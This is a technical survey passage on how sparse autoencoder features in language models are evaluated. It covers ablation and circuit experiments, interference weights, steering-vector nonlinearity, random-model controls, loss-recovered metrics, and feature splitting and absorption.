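In a model with several layers, logit weights measure only a feature's direct effect on the output. The feature may also affect the output indirectly by changing what later layers contribute, so interventions matter more in these models.

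Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature in Pythia-70M that is active on apostrophes. The model's score for "s", which follows the apostrophe in possessives and in "let's", fell the most. Two other features are active on apostrophes in contexts such as "I'll" and "don't", so the effect on the output helps explain why the model has more than one apostrophe feature.

Their main experiment used the indirect object identification task, in which the model completes sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the correct answer is "Bob". A second version of each sentence replaced Bob with another name, such as Vanessa. They measured how many features they had to change in the original run to make the model predict what it predicts for the second version.

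They ran the larger model Pythia-410M on both versions and recorded the feature activations at one layer. In the run on the original sentence, they then replaced each residual stream vector x with

x′ = x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ)dⱼ

Here cⱼ is the activation of feature j in the original sentence, c̄ⱼ is its activation in the altered one, and the sum covers only the features chosen for the change. KL divergence measures the remaining difference between the two sets of predictions, and is zero when they are identical. An automated search over 50 examples ranked the features from most to least useful to change.

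Reducing the divergence by a given amount took fewer and smaller changes with features from a sparse dictionary than with directions from principal component analysis. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so the benefit does not come just from having a learned dictionary. However, the sparser dictionaries could not bring the divergence as close to zero, because they reconstructed the activations less accurately. The experiment covers one narrow task and does not compare the features with MLP neurons.

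Cunningham and colleagues worked backwards from a feature in the last layer of Pythia-70M that promotes closing parentheses. They took 20 passages in which this feature was strongly active, ablated each feature of the previous layer in turn, and kept the ones whose removal weakened it most. They repeated this layer by layer to build a tree of the features that caused it to activate. They also tried to find such connections from the weights alone, by passing one layer's features through the next MLP layer and comparing the results with the next layer's features, but found no meaningful matches. They suspected this was because a single feature direction on its own is unlike anything the MLP layer normally receives.

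### Feature circuits for verb agreement

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, extended this approach to whole networks of features. They trained separate dictionaries on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer in Pythia-70M, with 32,768 features in each. They then looked for the features that make the model choose a singular or plural verb.

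"Sparse Feature Circuits" measures a feature's importance by its indirect effect. Take the inputs "The teacher" and "The teachers", and let m be log P(are) − log P(is) for the next token. The feature's indirect effect is the change in m when the model reads "The teacher" but the feature's activation is set to its value on "The teachers". A large value means that the feature carries much of the information about whether the noun is singular or plural.

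The dictionaries contain nearly 600,000 features, too many to test one at a time, so Marks and colleagues estimated each feature's effect. They multiplied the slope of m with respect to the feature's activation by the difference in activation between the two inputs. A single slope underestimated effects in the earliest parts of the model, so they combined the slopes at ten points between the two activations. Features with large estimated effects form the nodes of the circuit, and the researchers used a similar calculation to choose the connections between them.

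To test a circuit C, they set every node outside it to its average value and computed

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every node set to its average value. A value of 1 means the circuit alone has the full model's average preference for the right verb, and 0 means it does no better than ∅. Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Ablating a few of the circuit's nodes destroyed the model's performance on the task, while getting the same effect from neurons required ablating hundreds.

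These numbers make the comparison look more one-sided than it is. Some nodes are error terms rather than features. Each error term contains everything that a dictionary failed to reconstruct at that place, and because it is a vector of 512 numbers, it can carry far more information than a neuron. Removing the error terms of the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The word "neuron" is also misleading, because Marks and colleagues use it for any coordinate of the vectors they decomposed. These vectors are layer outputs and residual stream states, not the hidden units of an MLP layer, and there is little reason to expect their individual coordinates to be meaningful.

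*RelP* (2025) also found about 100 features and 1,500 neurons, using a different way of estimating effects. It used the same dictionaries, so its result supports the search method more than the features. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) cites a newer finding that circuits of MLP activations can be as sparse as circuits of learned features. The advantage of dictionaries in the original experiment may therefore come partly from which axes they were compared with.

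Marks and colleagues examined in detail a small circuit for phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete". Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the boundary of the clause between the subject and the verb and help carry that information past it. This is a plausible account of how the model does the task, but the circuit, which at 86 nodes was small enough for people to label, had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so it left out most of the behaviour.

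A second experiment tested whether a person could use feature labels to predict the effect of removing features. Marks and colleagues took a classifier that was meant to recognise professions but had learned from data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person read the features in the classifier's circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession, without using any data that departed from this pattern. On balanced data, accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the rate at which the classifier's answers matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. The person's prediction, based on the features' apparent meaning, was largely right.

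### Interference weights

Even a perfect set of features would have some meaningless connections to the output. In model A, every feature reaches the logits through a residual stream of 128 dimensions. A logit weight is roughly the dot product of the vector that the feature adds to the residual stream and the token's unembedding vector. Thousands of features and tokens share these 128 dimensions, so most of the dot products cannot be exactly zero. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.09 in magnitude. These accidental connections are called interference weights.

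Two copies of the model, A and B, each have an Arabic feature. The activations of these two features have a correlation of 0.91, but their logit weights have a correlation of only 0.23. Both features strongly promote Arabic tokens, but their weights differ on the thousands of other tokens in the central peak of the distribution, where the weights look like noise. An extreme case is a pair of features that are active on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations such as "pone.0082392". Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, yet their logit weights are negatively correlated. The only token that both strongly promote is the full stop that follows "pone".

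Bricken and colleagues suspected that training does little to correct a feature's logit weights for tokens that other components already make implausible. They therefore multiplied each feature's activation by its logit weight for the token that came next in the text. By this measure, features with similar activations in models A and B also had similar effects.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, reproduced the pattern with 100 features in 20 dimensions, using the same kind of network as the original toy model of superposition. Ideally, the network would connect each feature only to its own output. They trained two networks from different random seeds. The weights from features to their own outputs were clearly positive in both networks, while the other weights varied independently. The note is informal, and its conclusions are tentative.

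An interference weight can be defined in more than one way. One definition is based on how the actual weight differs from the weight that a larger network without superposition would have. Another is based on whether removing the weight would raise the loss. These definitions can give different results, as the pentagon of five features in two dimensions shows. Without superposition, every weight between different features would be zero, but in the pentagon the weights are 0.309 between neighbours and −0.809 between non-neighbours, so all of them are interference by the first definition.

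With all active features at intensity 1, removing the weight from feature 1 to its neighbour, output 2, lowers output 2 from the correct value of 1 to 0.691 when features 1 and 2 are both present. When features 1 and 3 are present, it lowers output 2 from a false 0.309 to the correct 0. The harm and the benefit are equal if the two pairs are equally common. The weight from feature 1 to output 3 is only harmful. It matters only when features 1 and 3 are both present, and removing it would then raise output 3 from 0 to 0.691.

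Ignoring small weights does not reliably remove the noise. In the pentagon, the unintended weight of −0.809 is nearly as large as the intended weights of 1. In real models, useful weights can also be small enough to overlap with the noise, as some of the base64 feature's weights are. One reason is that a token such as "fr" is plausible in base64 but also common elsewhere, as an abbreviation for French, so the model should promote it only slightly.

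### Scoring the weights of a tiny language model

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) identifies individual interference weights in a trained transformer by their effect on its loss. The model has one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream, 1,024 MLP neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no layer normalisation, so the analysis needs no approximation like N.

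Researchers replaced a small transformer's MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features, then multiplied together the matrices connecting tokens, positions, features and logits. The resulting values are virtual weights, each giving the strength of one connection, which is the same in every context. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. Adding back the transcoder's error on each token made the rewritten model's output identical to the original's.

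They scored the weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's predictions would change without the weight. For a weight w from a source with activation s to a token with probability p, it is

effectiveness = ½ × average of (sw)² p(1 − p)

The average runs over about 537 million tokens of text. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed:

helpfulness = average of [ln(1 − p(1 − e⁻ˢʷ)) + sw if the token comes next]

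When a token has a probability of one in a million, a weight that adds 3 to its score contributes ½ × 9 × 0.000001, or 0.0000045, to the average for effectiveness. A weight that adds 0.5 to the score of a token with a probability of 0.3 contributes 0.026, nearly 6,000 times as much. The larger weight matters less because its token was already very unlikely. If that token never comes next, the logarithm is always negative and the weight can only be harmful.

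To complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model had to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any next token was for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight was harmful, and it was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights by effectiveness put "T" first and "E" second, both plausible continuations in capitals.

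A weight's size sometimes indicated how effective it was. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on pieces of Chinese characters, and these weights were helpful. But a feature for the endings of French and other European words had its largest weights on Arabic tokens, and these were ineffective or harmful. Ranking weights by effectiveness instead of size moved the Arabic tokens down, although some harmful weights remained near the top.

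Weights into a feature could be just as confusing. One feature is strongly active only on line breaks in blocks of code, yet its largest positive inputs came from positions in the text, and its direct input from the line break token was weakly positive. The position inputs cancelled almost exactly, because those that arrived through attention offset those that arrived directly. The most effective weights were negative ones from other whitespace tokens. Attention provides evidence of code at both line breaks and other whitespace, and the negative weights keep the feature off at the other whitespace.

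Across the model, the most effective weights were almost all helpful. In each family of connections, the most effective helpful weight scored at least ten times as high as any harmful one. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle range, so no cut-off on effectiveness separates them. The full model's loss on new text was 3.38, and removing the least effective weights first raised it as follows.

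| Virtual weights kept | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 0.011 |
| 15% | 0.070 |

Most of the virtual weights therefore have very little effect, but 15% of 331 million is still about 50 million, many times the number of parameters in the original model. When Turner and colleagues kept only about 1%, roughly the original number of parameters, performance fell sharply.

In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, though many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. But 2.4% of the weights would account for 90% of the total helpfulness in the sample, and 13.6% would account for 99%. These estimates assume that weights can be removed independently, and removing many at once may have a different effect.

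Turner and colleagues suspect that the remaining density comes from their choice of units, and that better features or groups of tokens would need fewer connections. Several of their transcoder features were polysemantic. The model was also trained on only about 98 million tokens, compared with 100 billion for models A and B, and its loss was still falling at the end, so the exact shares could well differ in a fully trained model. These doubts apply less to the "utions" example, because both ends of the connection are tokens and the result does not depend on whether the transcoder found the right features.

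### One direction with several effects

Logit weights, ablation and pinning are easiest to interpret if a direction has the same kind of effect at every strength. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows that this assumption can be badly wrong. The experiments change a model's behaviour by adding steering vectors to its activations. Gradient descent finds a vector that makes the desired responses more likely, while a penalty limits other changes to the model's predictions.

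Hewitt trained one vector to produce four different behaviours, such as a negative tone, at four different strengths. Each strength produced only its own behaviour. In another experiment, two vectors each produced one behaviour, but their sum produced an unrelated third. Hewitt presents the results as counterexamples to two claims of linear behaviour, that scaling a vector changes the intensity of its feature and that adding vectors combines their features.

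Simple versions of both effects can arise even when token scores respond linearly to the added vectors. Suppose that adding a vector at strength α gives three tokens scores of 5, 3 + α and 2α. The first token leads when α is below 2, the second between 2 and 3, and the third above 3. Or suppose that one vector adds 3 to token X and 2 to token Z, while another adds 3 to token Y and 2 to token Z. Their sum raises Z the most, although neither vector does so alone. This arithmetic probably does not account for whole behaviours in a deep model, but it shows that a change of output with strength does not by itself prove that a representation is non-linear. The results are more direct evidence against inferring what a direction represents from its effect at one strength.

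Hewitt searched for vectors with these odd properties, so the directions a model normally uses may not have them. Hewitt replies to this objection that nobody has given a defensible definition of a natural direction, and sees no reason to regard sparse autoencoder directions as more natural than trained steering vectors, which often steer better. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may behave linearly.

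Steering vectors and learned features seem to be different things in practice. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla used sparse autoencoders to decompose steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B-IT. Across four steering methods and five layers, the feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. Evidently, a vector can produce a behaviour without containing the feature thought to represent it. For the same reason, Hewitt's counterexamples do not show that the effects of learned features change with strength. Pinning a feature at several activations within its normal range would test this directly, whereas the Arabic experiment used only the maximum.

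## How much of the model the features explain, and whether they describe the data instead

Text has patterns whether or not a model has learned them. For example, Korean characters occur near other Korean characters, and any network that turns tokens into vectors will carry some of this structure into its activations. A dictionary trained on those activations may therefore find patterns in the text that have little to do with what the model learned. Even features that do belong to the model may cover only a small part of what it computes.

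### Shuffled weights

To test whether the features describe the model or only the data, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each weight matrix in a copy of model A, then trained a dictionary on the copy's activations. Shuffling kept the same numbers in each matrix but destroyed whatever the model had learned through their arrangement.

Many of the resulting features were active on a single token, such as "span", "file" or the full stop. Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as LaTeX or code, and the researchers could not make much sense of these.

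Single-token features can still appear after shuffling because the embedding table still gives each token its own fixed vector. The shuffled layers turn that vector into roughly the same activations wherever the token occurs, so a dictionary can lower its reconstruction error by assigning a direction to each common token.

The shuffled copy's features had a higher median automated score than A/1's, but A/1's features scored higher when rated by hand and in the test of promoted tokens. In that test, Claude's median accuracy for the shuffled copy was 50%, the same as guessing.

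These results are compatible because single-token features easily get high automated scores. Bricken and colleagues called a feature single-token if the same token had the largest activation in all 20 of its strongest examples. The shuffled copy had more of these features than A/1, and they were more consistent, with even their weakest activations on the same token. Among the remaining features, A/1's scored higher, and the shuffled copy's scored about as badly as neurons.

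An example shows how this affects the median. Suppose 60% of the features in one dictionary score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, while in another dictionary 20% score 0.9 and the rest score 0.6. The first has the higher median (0.9 against 0.6), although its mean is lower (0.58 against 0.66) and 40% of its features are poorly explained.

The hand ratings also gave points for sensible effects on the next token. These points were not available to the shuffled features, so part of A/1's lead has nothing to do with when its features are active. The effects on the output are the best evidence here that the features describe the model and not just the data, because the autoencoder's training did not use the output weights. But this evidence concerns typical features. A/1 also has single-token features, and their activations alone give no reason to attribute them to the transformer's training.

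### Random transformers of other sizes

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extended the test to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- a copy with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the original matrices
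- a similar copy that kept the trained embedding and unembedding
- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of the embedding each time a token occurred

The last version is a control in which descriptions should fail, because a token has no consistent vector.

A language model wrote descriptions of 100 features from each dictionary, then judged whether marked tokens fitted those descriptions (the fuzzing test). In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The random versions of small models such as Pythia-70M scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew.

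Heap and colleagues write that automated scores effectively separated the trained and random one-layer transformers in the 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues. But in that study's appendix, the random transformer, a shuffled copy of the trained one, had the higher median score, so the two studies agree more closely than Heap and colleagues suggest.

The features of trained and random models did differ in a way that the scores did not reflect. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature active on only one token has zero entropy. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, but in random models it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way, so their features remained tied to one or a few tokens. Entropy is only a rough guide to how abstract a feature is, since it was also high in the control, where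 the features had no meaning.

One possible reason why random networks look interpretable is that multiplying by a matrix preserves superposition. If an input vector is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of intensities and D holds the directions, then

Wx = (WD)z

Multiplying a sparse sum of directions by any matrix W gives another sparse sum of directions with the same intensities. A ReLU complicates this, but toy experiments suggested that the output of a random MLP layer may even look sparser than its input. Heap and colleagues left open how much each effect contributes.

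Random transformers did far worse than trained ones in the board-game experiments by Karvonen and colleagues. Heap and colleagues suggest that sparse patterns in language tend to correspond to meaning, which is not necessarily true in a board game. A knight's position also depends on the moves made so far, so a single-token feature does little to identify it. Board games are therefore a stricter test of what training adds.

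Researchers discussed these results in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, whose full title compares them to a brain-imaging study that appeared to find activity in a dead fish. One commenter attributed the similar scores to single-token features, noting that all three features shown for random models in the paper's appendix were of this kind. Another cited Leo Gao of OpenAI, who blamed the evaluation methods and was willing to bet that features from random networks were of much lower quality. The entropy results support him. There is little disagreement here, since Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores can't establish that dictionaries capture what a model has learned, not that dictionaries fail to do so.

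### Random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues kept the transformer unchanged and randomised parts of the dictionary, so their test concerns what the autoencoder learns rather than what the transformer learned. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with three kinds of restriction. A frozen decoder keeps its random directions, so training can change only which inputs activate each feature. A frozen encoder keeps its random detection weights, so training can change only the thresholds and the decoder. A soft-frozen decoder can move its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

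| BatchTopK dictionary, 160 features active | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how accurately the single best feature detects a concept, such as the language of a text; guessing would score 0.5. Editing measures whether swapping feature values can make the model place Paris in Japan while leaving other facts about Paris unchanged. The soft-frozen dictionary scored nearly as well as the fully trained one on automated interpretability, and about 30% of the features scored above 0.7 even with a frozen encoder.

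Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the restricted dictionaries match fully trained ones is too strong for the completely frozen versions. Across two models and three layers, the fully trained dictionary was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing. Each comparison used only three random seeds, so real differences may have gone undetected in some of the other 19.

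The soft-frozen dictionary does come close, but its restriction is loose. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of about 0.02 with any given feature. Turning it 37 degrees towards that feature raises the similarity to about 0.6, so the direction is no longer random in any useful sense. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows a similarity of about 0.31. Explained variance then fell to 0.69, but the probing score stayed at 0.64 and the editing score at 0.68.

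These results show that the usual tests barely distinguish a roughly right direction from a fully trained one, but they are weaker evidence that random directions are good enough. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports a related problem in dictionaries trained with limited compute. Their reconstruction error seemed to have leveled off, but the similarity between directions from different seeds was within 1.5% of that expected between random dictionaries.

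There is also some evidence that features depend on the model. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, analysed features from weights alone and checked the results by ablation. Semantic features varied with depth differently in models that use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding than in models that don't. Text alone can't explain that difference, though an untrained model with the same design might reproduce part of it.

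A high interpretability score shows only that a language model can describe a feature's activations well enough to predict them on test text. The pattern in those activations may come from the text or from the transformer's training, and the score doesn't show whether the transformer's predictions depend on it.

### Loss recovered

To measure how much of a layer a dictionary covers, researchers replace the layer's activation vector on every token with the dictionary's reconstruction and let the model finish its predictions. They then compare the resulting loss with two others:

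loss recovered = (L₀ − L_dict) / (L₀ − L_model)

L_model is the loss of the unchanged model, L_dict is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the layer's activations, and L₀ is the loss when those activations are set to zero. If these are 3.50, 3.92 and 5.50, the loss recovered is (5.50 − 3.92)/(5.50 − 3.50), or 79%.

The losses in this example are invented, but Bricken and colleagues do report 79% for A/1. The largest dictionary, A/5, recovers 94.5%. With the same invented losses, A/1's reconstruction would raise the model's loss by 0.42 and A/5's by 0.11. A/5 uses 131,072 features, 32 times as many as A/1, to describe a layer of 512 neurons.

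Using the deleted layer as the baseline inflates the score because the rest of the model was trained with the layer present. Part of what the layer adds to the residual stream is nearly the same on every token, so it can be restored without any information about the text. Even with every feature off, the autoencoder outputs its constant vector b. Suppose that b alone lowered the loss from 5.50 to 4.50. A dictionary with no active features would then recover 50%. With 4.50 as the baseline, the 79% in the example would become 0.58/1.00, or 58%.

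Bricken and colleagues considered their percentages overestimates for this reason. They also mention informal experiments, without publishing the data, in which a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP layer reached similarly high percentages. A small layer presumably learns the most common patterns first, and these account for most of the improvement in loss. A/1 could likewise recover 79% of the loss while missing most of the layer's rarer features. The researchers expect a long tail of these rarer features, with each further improvement in loss requiring more of them.

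The measure also doesn't depend on how sparse or interpretable the features are. A dictionary with one direction for each of the 512 neurons could reconstruct every activation vector exactly and recover 100% of the loss, but it would explain nothing new. Features that nobody can interpret count as much as those for Arabic or DNA.

A stricter test would replace each feature's activation with the value a language model predicts from the feature's description. Bricken and colleagues estimated that a simple version of this test with 100,000 features would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for one passage of 4,096 tokens, at 2023 prices. They still believe the 79% measures something real, because individual features have the expected effects when ablated or pinned. That seems right for the features they examined, but those experiments don't show how much of the 79% comes from features a person can understand.

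Loss recovered can't be used to compare trained and random transformers either. Heap and colleagues note that a random transformer predicts very badly with or without the reconstruction.

### Lost performance as training compute

In 2024, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq proposed a stricter measure, based on how much training compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss as the model with the dictionary inserted. He argued that an increase in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because improvements become harder to get as the loss falls.

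Suppose that the loss depends on training compute as

L = 1.7 + 0.3 × C^(−0.15)

where C is compute as a multiple of what the original model used. The original has C = 1 and a loss of 2.0. If deleting the activations raises the loss to 12 and inserting the dictionary raises it to 2.2, the loss recovered is 9.8/10, or 98%. But an ordinary model would reach a loss of 2.2 with only about a thirtieth of the compute.

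*Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) reports that inserting a TopK autoencoder's reconstructions into GPT-4 raised the loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Bushnaq considered this the best result reported at the time, and guessed that the equivalent share of compute for most dictionaries would be between 1% and 10%, or lower. These figures are for one dictionary at one place in the model, and tracing circuits may require inserting several at once.

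Gao largely agreed, and said the zero baseline gives misleadingly large numbers. He also wanted to judge dictionaries by whether people can give necessary and sufficient conditions for a feature to be active. Neel Nanda accepted the basic point but thought the right scaling curve is usually hard to find. He normally reports the plain increase in loss. He also guessed that dictionaries could be useful despite a large loss of effective compute, and preferred to judge them by how well they help with practical tasks.

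A figure of 10% means that GPT-4 with the dictionary inserted has about the same loss as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. That model may lack some abilities altogether, whereas GPT-4 with the dictionary might keep them and become slightly worse at everything. The figure therefore doesn't show how much of GPT-4 the dictionary captures.

Bricken and colleagues give no compute figure for model A, but their comparison with a small MLP layer serves much the same purpose, since it also tests what a weaker network could achieve. Bushnaq made an exception for models so small that they have hardly any performance to lose.

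### What the dictionaries miss

If a dictionary lacks a feature with direction w, the reconstruction error x − x̂ should contain w multiplied by the feature's intensity. A linear readout of x can often estimate that intensity, so when features are missing, a linear map of x should predict part of the error.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Linear maps predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the dictionary, and usually 70% to 95% of the variance in their squared lengths. Engels et al. checked that these results did not come mostly from undoing shrinkage.

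Larger dictionaries had smaller errors than small ones, but their errors were high on mostly the same tokens. In the middle layers examined, the part of the error that a linear map could not predict stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, when the number of active features was held fixed. If this trend continues, adding features will never remove that part.

The non-linear part of the error also seems to contain fewer undiscovered features. When Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on it, the reconstruction was worse and the features were less interpretable than for the linear part. The non-linear part still raised the model's loss about as much as its size would suggest. Choosing the feature activations with a more thorough search reduced it only slightly. Predicting it from the outputs of dictionaries at earlier points in the model reduced it more.

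Engels and colleagues also describe a dispute over whether dictionary errors are unusually damaging. Wes Gurnee found that these errors raise the loss more than random changes of the same length. Later studies found that they don't raise it more than changes of the same length in the direction from one real activation vector to another. The errors therefore seem to lie in directions that the model ordinarily uses, where any change of that size does similar damage.

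Some of the structure that dictionaries miss is specific to particular subjects. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes dictionaries trained on text from a single domain. They explained about 15 to 20% more variance than general-purpose dictionaries for the same Gemma models, at every level of sparsity, and also recovered more of the loss. A general dictionary probably uses most of its features for patterns common to many kinds of text, leaving too few for any one subject.

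A dictionary can also leave gaps when its training text differs from the test text. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions that the errors of an optimal dictionary must meet. Dictionaries trained on web text failed these conditions when tested on code, most clearly for features that respond to whitespace in code but to formatting or byte-level details in web text. The dictionaries for models A and B avoid this mismatch because the autoencoders and the transformers were trained on the same collection of text.

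*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* shows that feature hedging can affect even an optimal dictionary, so part of what the dictionary misses can be hidden inside features that look correct instead of appearing in the reconstruction error.

The size of the error is also a poor guide to its importance. Squared error measures distance between activation vectors, and *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that this doesn't directly measure whether a property remains readable from the reconstruction. A dictionary can drop a property that accounts for 0.1% of the variance and still explain the other 99.9%. Conversely, an error of any size in model A would change no prediction if it were confined to the dimensions of the activation space that don't affect the output.

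## Whether there is one correct set of features

A dictionary can miss features only if the model has a definite set of them. The argument for such a set is that a trained model represents a finite number of true features, and that a dictionary with enough units and training data comes close to finding all of them. If so, the features found by larger dictionaries and repeated training runs should increasingly agree.

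Bricken and colleagues conjecture that a dictionary of unlimited size would contain an idealised set of features. They suggest that the true features come in tight groups, and that a smaller dictionary represents roughly the same features with fewer, less specific units. If they are right, researchers don't need to know the correct number of features in advance, and a small dictionary can summarise a large model.

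*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* defines a canonical set of units as one that is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). A dictionary can fail one of these conditions and meet the others, so each needs its own test.

### Feature splitting

When Bricken and colleagues enlarged their dictionaries, narrower features replaced broad ones, an effect they called feature splitting. A/0, a dictionary of 512 features, has one feature for base64, which is active on every token of a base64 string. A/1, with 4,096 features, has three. One responds to letters in base64, one responds to digits, and the third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. This third feature responds to base64 strings that encode ordinary ASCII text. The strings that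 activated it most strongly contained stretches that decode to readable characters, unlike the top strings for the other two features. A/2, with 16,384 features, has many more base64 features.

The word "the" splits even further in A/4, a still larger dictionary, where more than a hundred features respond mainly to it, each in a different kind of text. These are called token-in-context features. The narrower features also promote more specific words. The feature in A/0 for "the" in mathematical prose promotes general words such as "remainder" and "theorem", while a feature in A/2 for "the" in machine learning text promotes "dataset" and "classifier".

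Splitting also explains some features that had looked like mistakes. Small dictionaries contain features that are active on every occurrence of one token, such as a "P" that begins a word. Such a feature would be of little use in an MLP layer, because the direct path from the embedding to the output can already learn which tokens follow "P". In larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found many "P" features for different contexts, with different effects on the output. The single-token feature apparently combined these.

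One interpretation is that the fine structure is real and small dictionaries are too coarse to show it. The direct path can supply the effect of the current token, and an MLP layer is well suited to detecting combinations, so we would expect to find combinations there. The ASCII feature is good evidence for this interpretation, since nobody was looking for it.

The other reading is that the model has a feature for "the" and a feature for machine learning text, and the dictionary merges them because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active unit than for two. The narrower predictions don't rule this out. Effects on logits add, so effects on the odds multiply. If "the" multiplies the odds of every noun by 20, and the subject multiplies the odds of every machine learning term by 20, the odds of "dataset" rise 400-fold without any unit for the combination. An effect on some token's logit that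 differs from the sum of the two individual effects would be evidence for a separate unit.

Bricken and colleagues also linked features with similar activations across dictionaries of different sizes. They found that features at one size both split and merged to form the features at the next, so the pattern of refinement is not a tree, in which features would only split.

### Composed features

*Canonical Units* illustrates the merging with coloured shapes. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six features, one for each colour and each shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time. Nine features, one for each combination, can do it with only one active. If the dictionary has room for nine, sparsity favours combinations such as "blue square", and no unit represents blue on its own. Merging two planted features that always occur together also reduces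 the number of active features from two to one, but here colour and shape are independent.

A dictionary needs 20 units to represent ten colours and ten shapes separately, but 100 to represent every combination of a colour and a shape. A small dictionary is therefore more likely to contain the simple features and a large one the combinations, which is close to the opposite of the conjecture.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, researchers looked for features that are combinations of others by training a second dictionary, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of a first dictionary with 49,152 features for GPT-2 small. The meta-SAE had 2,304 units and used about four to reconstruct each direction. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into units for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A language model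 that read the descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-SAE's units also resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of similar size.

However, the parts explain only 55% of the variance in the directions. The rest could be noise or something specific to Einstein. Related features also tend to have overlapping directions, so a direction for a German physicist would be partly predictable from "German" and "scientist" even if the model represented Einstein as a single feature. The experiment shows that features in a large dictionary share a good deal of structure, but it is weaker evidence that they contain nothing else.

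The same study tested completeness by moving features from one dictionary into another. If adding a feature to a smaller dictionary lowers the reconstruction error, the smaller one lacked that information, whereas a rise in error means it already had the information and now counts it twice. Between dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features, 657 features in the larger one had no close counterpart in the smaller, and adding such features mostly lowered the error. One of them responds to "make sure", and where it was active, the smaller dictionary's squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, twice the rise in the larger dictionary. A small dictionary therefore omits some of the information in a large one entirely, rather than only summarizing it.

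### Absorption

Feature splitting can be harmless. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, one feature responds to tokens that start with "l" and another to tokens that start with "L". Anyone who wants to detect the letter in either case can use both.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a more troublesome case in another dictionary for the same model. One feature responds to tokens starting with "S". It detects them with an F1 score of 0.81, and its strongest examples show no sign of a problem. But it does not activate on the token "short". A narrower feature, which responds only to variants of the word "short", activates instead.

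The activations still contain the information that "short" starts with S, and a linear probe trained on first letters can read it. To locate this information, the researchers prompted the model for the word's first letter and ablated features one at a time. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it is about five times as active on this token, so it supplies a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. After they removed that component from the "short" feature, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

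Chanin and colleagues use the term absorption for cases where a narrow feature takes over part of a broader one, which then stays off where it should be on. The training objective causes this whenever one feature implies another. They showed this with four perpendicular planted features, each with intensity 1. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with four units recovered them all. The researchers then made the second feature occur only together with the first, while keeping the first present on 25% of inputs and the second on 5%.

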